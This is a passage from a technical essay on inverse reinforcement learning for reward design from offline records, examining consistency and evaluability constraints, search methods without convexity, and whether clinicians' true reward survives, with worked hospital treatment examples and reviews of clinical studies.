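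The term comes from *Reducing Revenue to Welfare Maximization* (2013), in which Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg designed auctions using an algorithm that could find the most valuable allocation of goods only approximately. They ran the ellipsoid method despite the lack of convexity and proved that the resulting auction was still approximately optimal. Their proof works because the oracle's errors are confined between two convex regions, the true region and a slightly shrunken version of it. The oracle accepts only points inside the true region, and its cuts never remove any of the shrunken one.

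The consistency oracle of Huang and colleagues has a similar safeguard. If the solver's error is at most η, the oracle never cuts away a reward that is consistent at tolerance ε, and it accepts only rewards that are consistent at ε + η. They then multiply an accepted reward's weights by ε/(ε + η), which shrinks the gap between the experts and the best policy enough to meet the original tolerance. This doesn't work with the ratio test, because rescaling the weights doesn't change a ratio.

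Even with a perfect solver, the evaluability cut can remove the entire admissible set, so the proofs for weird separation oracles don't extend to it.

Estimating values from records can also make the consistency cut unsafe. The cut is valid because μ′ belongs to a real policy, but an importance-sampling estimate of μ′ may be higher than any policy can achieve. In the earlier case, the archive happens to contain 24 records of B, so B's estimated value is 3.6. With 88 records each of A and C, practice averages 2.56. When the oracle is queried at (0.5, 0.5), 3.6 is more than 1.25 × 2.56 = 3.2, so it returns the cut 0.4(w₁ + w₂) ≤ 0, which again removes every permitted weight vector. But B's true value is 3, and these weights are consistent. Prasad and colleagues' assurance that the oracle still accepts every point in the set therefore holds for errors in the solver but not for errors in the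 estimates.

### Round cones and flat cones

For a single policy, the shape of the evaluable region depends on how one computes the lower bound. Let m = √(2 ln(2/δ)/N), treating N − 1 as N, and leave out the last term of the Bernstein bound. Applied directly to the value, the test is

m × (standard deviation of w·μ̂⁽ⁿ⁾ across trajectories) ≤ Δ_e w·μ̂.

The standard deviation takes account of how errors in different features move together. The weights that pass typically form a second-order cone, which has a round or oval cross-section like an ice-cream cone. Prasad and colleagues instead bound each feature separately. If s_k is the standard deviation of feature k, their test is

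m × (|w₁|s₁ + |w₂|s₂ + …) ≤ Δ_e w·μ̂.

This gives a polyhedral cone that lies inside the round one, because the spread of a sum is never greater than the sum of the spreads.

Robust optimisation, which seeks decisions that still work when some of the numbers are uncertain, involves the same choice. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) explains that a linear problem becomes a second-order cone programme if the uncertain numbers lie in an ellipsoid, but stays linear if they lie in a flat-sided set. Bounding each feature separately gives a box, which is one such flat-sided set. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a study of the loads that structures can bear, says that a box ignores correlation between the uncertain quantities and generally makes solutions too conservative.

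The loss is greatest when errors cancel. Suppose every recorded patient followed the protocol, so that importance weights add no noise. Average relief and average freedom from side effects are both 3, but a patient who gets one point more relief than average always gets one point less freedom from side effects. The allowance for error, m × s_k, is 1.5 for each feature. With equal weights, every patient's outcome is worth exactly 3, so the protocol's value is certain and the direct test gives a relative drop of zero. The feature-by-feature test subtracts 1.5 and gives a drop of 50%.

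With Δ_e = 0.4, the direct test requires 1.5 × |w₁ − w₂| ≤ 1.2, which accepts every w₁ from 0.1 to 0.9. The feature-by-feature test requires 1.5 ≤ 1.2 for all permitted weights, so it accepts none. Real errors rarely cancel this neatly, but treatments often trade benefits against side effects, so the feature-by-feature test is likely to reject some weights that the direct test would accept. Standard software can handle round cones, so the direct test is probably worth the extra computation. However, using it wouldn't make the evaluable set convex, since the set would still be a union of cones.

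### What the search guarantees

Huang and colleagues proved that the ellipsoid method can solve their maxmin game exactly, in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. But the method is slow in this setting, because the search must itself run the ellipsoid method to answer each query about which feature expectations are achievable. They therefore used follow-the-perturbed-leader and proved a weaker guarantee for it. With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the worst-case value of the resulting policy is below the best possible by at most

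k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/√T,

where k is the number of features and T is the number of rounds.

With three features, twenty rounds and ξ = 0.05, this gives the bound of about 26 mentioned earlier, which is too loose to be useful. Reducing it to 0.3 would take about 150,000 rounds. But the method can do much better than its bound. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, with 25 features, it appeared to settle after 325 rounds. For their main terrain experiment, they ran 5,000 rounds and averaged the policies from the last 2,500.

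More rounds wouldn't extend the guarantee to the search for a nearby admissible reward. The proof relies on the agent doing almost as well over all the rounds as it could have with the best single policy, and on the opponent doing almost as well as it could have with the single reward that is worst for the agent. Together these imply that the average policy is nearly the best against the worst reward. The modified routine has no such opponent, so the second condition no longer holds.

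The treatment example shows how the routine can go wrong. Suppose a designer proposes (0.5, 0.5) and the routine adds no random numbers to the feature expectations. The initial check correctly rejects these weights because B has too few records. In a later round, the random numbers added to the weights may make A the best policy. The routine then writes both constraints for A, and (0.5, 0.5) satisfies them because A has 90 records and is worth only 2.5 under these weights. The nearest permitted weights are therefore the designer's own, which the initial check rejected.

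A round that trains C gives the same result, while a round that trains B leaves no permitted weights. If the routine skipped rounds that train B, it would return (0.5, 0.5) with a mixture of A and C. Under those weights, the mixture is worth 2.5, current practice 2.55, and B 3. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that each round's constraints don't fully specify the admissible set, and in this example the constraints describe the wrong policy.

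Follow-the-perturbed-leader doesn't always need convexity. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, proved that its average regret, the shortfall from the best single decision in hindsight, still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T when the losses aren't convex, provided a solver can find a nearly optimal decision for the losses so far. They also showed that no deterministic method can make the average regret vanish in such problems. When two players use the method against each other, the result is a random mixture of decisions for each player. Patients can receive a random mixture of policies, whose feature expectations are averaged. A random choice between the rewards (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3) is also harmless because both are admissible, but it can't safely be replaced with the average reward.

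### Searching without convexity

The union of cones suggests a more reliable search. For each candidate policy, with feature expectations μ_π, a designer can look for the weights nearest to the original proposal that satisfy

w·μ_π ≥ w·μ, for every other policy,

w·μ_π ≤ Δ_c w·μ_b, and

w·μ_lb ≥ (1 − Δ_e) w·μ_π.

Each of these problems is convex, so standard methods solve it reliably. The designer then compares the answers. For a proposal of w₁ = 0.55, the nearest admissible weights are w₁ = 0.667 for treatment A and w₁ = 0.333 for treatment C. Treatment B has no admissible weights. The designer would normally choose 0.667 because it is closer to the proposal, but can also see that 0.333 leads to a different treatment.

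Listing every policy is difficult, but only those at the corners of the achievable region matter. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* shows how to list the corners on the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one feature without losing on another. The algorithm finds one of these corners, then tries every change to a single action in a single state. It keeps the changes that lead to new corners of the front and repeats from there. This works because neighbouring corners almost always differ in one state. With twenty states and two actions, each step compares twenty alternatives instead of a million policies. For an example of this size, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also gives a limit of twenty neighbours on the front for each corner when policies are judged by their long-run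 average cost.

The front covers only rewards with positive weights. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad would have to repeat the search with that feature's sign reversed, which means up to eight searches for three features. The algorithm also requires the transition probabilities, so it can't be used on the ventilator data, for which the hospital has only records.

For such problems, the safest option is to test a finite list of weights and choose the closest one that passes, as Prasad and colleagues also did. This sweep doesn't use cuts or averages, so it still works when the admissible set has gaps, although the designer still has to correct for repeated testing. It can also miss a narrow admissible region. In the example, steps of 0.2 in w₁ would test 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and all six would fail. Each admissible interval is only 0.0625 wide, so only steps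 of that size or smaller are sure to hit both.

Combining the two approaches solves this problem with little computation. The six tests find all three treatments, and the inequalities above give the exact limits of each admissible interval without further training. In a larger problem, the list could miss a policy that is best only between two of the tested weights, and a neighbouring policy's cone would then appear too wide. The designer can catch this error by training a new policy on the chosen weights and applying both tests to it.

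## Whether the true reward survives the narrowing

If one of the constraints excludes the true reward, no search can return it. How much this matters depends on why someone wants a reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces two motives to Ng and Russell: modelling how people and animals behave, and giving a machine a reward that lets it act successfully. A researcher who wants to know what clinicians value has failed if the true reward is excluded, but a designer who wants good and safe treatment might accept a different reward that leads to it.

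These aims can require different answers even from the same set of candidates. Lazzati and Metelli show that the reward with the smallest worst-case error over a set need not belong to the set. In the three-treatment example, the admissible set runs from 0.271 to 0.333 and from 0.667 to 0.729, so the estimate of w₁ with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which is off by at most 0.229. But a designer who used 0.5 in the reward would get treatment B, which has too few records to evaluate.

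### What an honest tolerance guarantees

The consistency constraint keeps the true reward whenever the demonstrators' shortfall under that reward is within the stated tolerance, because the set is defined to contain all weights that meet this condition. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that the condition holds in their recovery bounds.

If the true weights in the example are (0.5, 0.5), the best treatment is worth 1.18 times as much as current practice, and a tolerance of Δ_c = 1.25 keeps the true reward. If the true weights are (0.9, 0.1), the ratio is 1.45, so the same tolerance excludes it. The designer cannot detect this, because the consistent set is the same in both cases.

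The records can show that a tolerance is too small, but not that it is large enough. No permitted weights are consistent at Δ_c = 1.10, so the clinicians must fall short by more than that. The smallest tolerance that leaves any weights is 1.176, but the clinicians' actual shortfall could be as high as 1.57. Tightening the tolerance until almost no weights remain is risky because it always leaves w₁ between 1/3 and 2/3, the weights that make average practice look best, whatever the clinicians value.

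### When the best treatment is rare

Evaluability has no such guarantee, because it measures the data and not the experts' goals. If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), they pass the consistency test but fail the evaluability test, because only 10% of clinicians choose B, the best treatment. With 415 records from the same clinicians, the weights would pass the evaluability test too.

This can happen even with nearly optimal experts, because they can get almost the best results while rarely doing what the best policy would do. Suppose 95% of clinicians choose a new treatment with scores (2.95, 2.95) and the other 5% choose B, the best policy's choice. Together, their choices achieve over 98% of the best value under the true weights, but B has only ten of the 200 records and a relative drop of 0.84. The true reward is much more likely to survive when most experts already follow the best policy,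 but then a hospital has little to gain from learning a new one.

Rejecting the weights (0.5, 0.5) can also mislead a researcher about the clinicians' values. The nearest admissible weights are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Either would suggest that clinicians care twice as much about one feature as the other, when they care equally about both.

### Designing a reward instead of discovering one

Prasad and colleagues can fairly reply that their subject is reward design. On this view, rejecting (0.5, 0.5) means that the hospital can't yet check the policy this goal calls for and so shouldn't deploy it, though the goal may still be the right one.

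This is a good argument against giving everyone B based on 20 records, but a weaker one for changing the reward, because the hospital could keep both its goal and its current practice. Moving the weights to (2/3, 1/3) leads to treatment A, which is slightly worse than current practice under the true weights.

Prasad and colleagues also describe reward design as one step in a longer process that can gradually push observed behaviour towards better policies. Each new policy produces new records, which might make more rewards evaluable, depending on what the hospital tries. The table shows three ways of treating the next 200 patients and how each would affect the evidence on B.

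| Treatment of the next 200 patients | Records of B among all 400 | Relative drop for B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives A | 20 | 0.59 |
| Current practice continues | 40 | 0.41 |
| 20% receive B | 60 | 0.32 |

Deploying A makes B slightly harder to evaluate, while continuing current practice almost brings B within the limit of 0.4. Repeated deployment may work better for long protocols, where a small change can bring patients into situations that the old records didn't cover. In the example, however, the set widens fastest if the hospital deliberately gives more patients B, and a hospital willing to do this is no longer restricted to batch data.

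### Admitted weights near the true ones

Prasad and colleagues report that the admitted weights cluster near the true rewards in their simulated tasks. This is weak evidence that the true reward usually survives, because the demonstrators were noisy versions of a good policy, which made the result likely from the start. The noise came from Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with the expert's estimate of its value. The action the expert considers best is therefore the most common one in every state.

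For the treatment example with true weights (0.5, 0.5), Boltzmann exploration gives B a share of

1/(1 + 2e^(−0.5/τ)),

where τ is a temperature that sets how random the choices are. This share is never below a third, so B would have about 67 or more of the 200 records, well above the 38 it needs. A hospital where 90% of clinicians avoid the best treatment can't arise this way. Over many steps, complete matches with the best policy could still be rare, so the experiments aren't trivial. But they test the constraints only on demonstrators who favour the best action, and the true reward is most at risk when demonstrators neglect it.

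### Separating unsupported rewards from wrong ones

An evaluability test excludes a reward when there is too little data to evaluate it, even though it might be the true one. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues avoid this by bounding the feasible reward set with a subset and a superset.

They start by relaxing the definition of the feasible set. Earlier definitions required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues require only that it achieve the best possible total from the usual starting states, so the records don't have to show what the expert would do elsewhere. To allow for actions that the records don't cover, they consider every environment that agrees with the records, and define two sets:

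- The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in all of these environments.
- The super-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in at least one of them.

The real environment is one of those considered, so its feasible set must lie between the two sets. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter pair can be learned from the same kind of data.

Suppose every clinician at a hospital gives B, another hospital's records show the results of A, and nobody has tried C. General medical knowledge implies that C scores at most 2 for relief and 4 for freedom from side effects. B is at least as good as A when w₁ ≤ 2/3. If C has its highest possible scores, B is at least as good as C only when w₁ ≥ 1/2. If C has very low scores, B is better than C at every weight. The sub-feasible set therefore runs from 1/2 to 2/3 and the super-feasible set from 0 to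 2/3. A weight of 0.6 fits the clinicians' behaviour whatever C's scores are, 0.8 never fits, and whether 0.4 fits depends on C's scores. With C's actual scores of (1, 4), the feasible set runs from 1/3 to 2/3, so 0.4 fits.

With few records, the estimates of where recorded actions lead may also be wrong. An algorithm called PIRLO therefore considers every set of transition probabilities close enough to the observed frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ, its smaller set contains only feasible rewards and its larger set contains all of them. An empty set and the set of all rewards would also meet this guarantee, so Lazzati and colleagues further prove that both sets approach their targets as the data grow. They suggest using PIRLO to check rewards produced by other methods, and tried this on motorway driving data.

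In the divided hospital, the same bracket protects the true reward, but at realistic archive sizes it may leave the designer with most of the original choice of weights. This example sets Δ_c = 1.25, treats the value of current practice as known, and drops the last term of the Bernstein bound. It also lets each treatment's value lie as far above its estimate as the shortened bound allows it to lie below. With 200 records, B's value could be anywhere from 1.27 to 4.73, and every permitted weight, including the true 0.5, is undecided. With 800 records, the designer can rule out w₁ below 0.145 or above 0.855. No weight is certain to be consistent until the archive reaches about 17,000 records.

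Lazzati and colleagues also prove a negative result for records that come only from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. A reward is then certain to be feasible only if it gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in each state the expert visits. This is because an untried action might lead to the same next states as the expert's, leaving only the immediate reward to distinguish them. The condition excludes rewards under which the expert accepts something unpleasant now for a later benefit, such as a test that leads to better treatment. The sub-feasible set can include such rewards if the records include another action that leads to different next states. Variation between clinicians is therefore useful evidence about their goals, even if some of it is error.

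*Reward Compatibility*, the 2025 follow-up by Lazzati and colleagues, uses the best and worst scores described earlier to extend the approach to experts who fall short of optimal by an amount within a known range. The algorithm for fixed data still requires a finite list of states and actions. Lazzati and colleagues leave larger problems to future work because their definition of coverage doesn't carry over to them. To use the method on the ventilator records, a hospital would first have to group patients' conditions into a manageable number of states.

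### Inferring clinicians' goals from hospital records

Early clinical work shows that a good match with behaviour can reveal little about goals. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer, from clinicians' decisions, the seven constants in a ventilation reward built by Prasad, Cheng and colleagues. They used 566 admissions for training and 141 for testing. Every ten minutes, the policy chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four sedative levels to use.

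Apprenticeship learning, which compares feature expectations, didn't converge on these data. Yu and colleagues attribute this to features that depended on how long patients stayed and how often they needed the tube, both of which reflected many things besides the quality of care. They switched to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for weights that make the recorded actions probable. The consistency constraint also relies on feature expectations, so it may have the same weakness as apprenticeship learning.

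The learned weights ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. The resulting policy matched 53.9% of the clinicians' combined decisions, but a policy trained with equal weights matched 53.5%. Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors give priority to stable vital signs and time on the ventilator. The evidence for this is weak, since equal weights predict the decisions almost as well. Three randomly chosen sets of weights matched only 14% to 24% of decisions, so the records are evidence against some rewards.

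Yu and colleagues also compared expert and non-expert cases, counting a case as expert if the patient was intubated once and had a successful breathing trial. The inferred reward described the supposedly better care less well. The learned policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions in the expert cases, compared with 63.4% in patients intubated more than once. Yu and colleagues suggest that experts' rewards are harder to infer, but the gap may also arise because patients with several intubations stay longer and so supply more of the training data.

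### Filtering out unusual decisions

Prasad and colleagues suggest weighting clinicians so that a learned policy resembles the best of them instead of the average, but it is difficult to decide who is best. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) mentions keeping only records with good outcomes but calls this naive. Sicker patients have worse outcomes even with excellent care, so this filter partly selects healthier patients. In the same work, a reward also fails if its policy takes actions that clinicians rarely or never take. That rule would reject the true weights in the treatment example for much the same reason as the evaluability test.

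In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) filter patient records by treatment decisions instead of outcomes. They used intensive-care records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, and grouped patients' conditions into 200 states. They fitted a maximum-entropy reward to all the records, ranked the records by how far the treatments fell short of the best available ones under this reward, removed the worst half, and refitted the reward.

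It is unclear whether the filter was removing bad care, because removal had no detectable association with death in hospital for either condition. Bovenzi and colleagues point out that death is only one outcome, but the study reports no other, so it offers little independent evidence that the removed decisions were mistakes. They also estimate that, among patients with low blood pressure, Black patients would gain more than White patients from consensus treatment. They measure this gain with the learned reward, so the estimate also depends on the consensus being right.

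Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a clear consensus. In the divided hospital, a maximum-entropy fit would give relief and freedom from side effects a weight of about −1.5 each, because B has the highest combined score and clinicians rarely choose it. The filter would then remove all 20 records of B first, even though these are the only optimal decisions in the archive if the true weights are (0.5, 0.5).

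### When clinicians know more than the records show

Clinicians may also look divided because they are responding to something the records omit. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe one treatment for low blood pressure and another for high. If the data set omits blood pressure, a quarter of the doctors' decisions may look like errors even though every one was right.

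Unrecorded reasons for a choice can make a treatment look better than it is, which could change the verdict on B. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and B is worth 3 to the patients who received it but would be worth only 2 to everyone else. Giving everyone B would then be worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1, less than the 2.55 of current practice. With 200 records, B would fail the evaluability test, which would happen to prevent this mistake, but with 415 records B would pass.

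Benac and colleagues estimate how much information might be missing. They fit one reward to all the records, then hold it fixed and find the smallest adjustments to each patient's reward that make the recorded actions look nearly optimal. In simulated navigation tasks, the average adjustment was 1.2 or 1.1 when one hidden fact determined the expert's route, and 2.7 when two did. In a cancer simulator, it rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as they hid more of the patient's condition.

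On real intensive care records of low blood pressure, the shared reward matched 63% of treatment decisions, and adding the adjustments raised the match to 89%. Some of this improvement is expected because the method fits up to 120 numbers to each patient's own record. The adjustments can also absorb a clinician's mistakes or personal goals, and Benac and colleagues state that they assume the doctors are experts. A large adjustment is therefore a reason to distrust the shared reward as a standard for evaluation, but it doesn't show whether the clinicians knew more, had different goals or made errors.

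Other evidence in the archive might help distinguish these explanations. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns objectives from clinical narratives rather than from recorded actions alone. For instance, a note that a patient was especially worried about side effects would explain a choice of C that otherwise looks like poor care.

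### A test with a rare best action

The most direct way to test whether the true reward survives is to use a simulator with a known reward and make the best action rare. The treatment example gives a prediction for such a test. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the clinicians who don't choose B split evenly between A and C. With exact values and Δ_c = 1.25, the consistency test keeps the true reward in every row below. The last column shows how often an archive of 200 records would contain the 38 records of B needed to pass the evaluability test at Δ_e = 0.4.

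| Share of clinicians who choose B | Chance that the true reward is evaluable |
|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% |
| 15% | 7% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 25% | 98% |

The HIV simulator would allow a more realistic version. Researchers could combine records from many experts who always give both drugs, many who give none, and a few who follow the best schedule, instead of adding random choices to one good policy. They could then vary the share of good experts and the number of records, and count how often each constraint keeps the true reward. In a second version, they could leave part of the patient's condition out of the records, as Benac and colleagues did, to see whether the constraints still keep the true reward when experts know more than the data show.

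Such a test should also measure how well the final policy does under the true reward. For the HIV simulator, Prasad and colleagues report how the weights changed but not how well the resulting policies performed. A fair comparison would include current practice, the policy for the designer's original reward, and a policy that hedges across the consistent rewards. If the constraints excluded the true reward but policies from admissible rewards still did at least as well as these three, the exclusion would matter little for design. If they often did worse than current practice, a designer would do better to keep the original reward and apply the evaluability test only to the policy.
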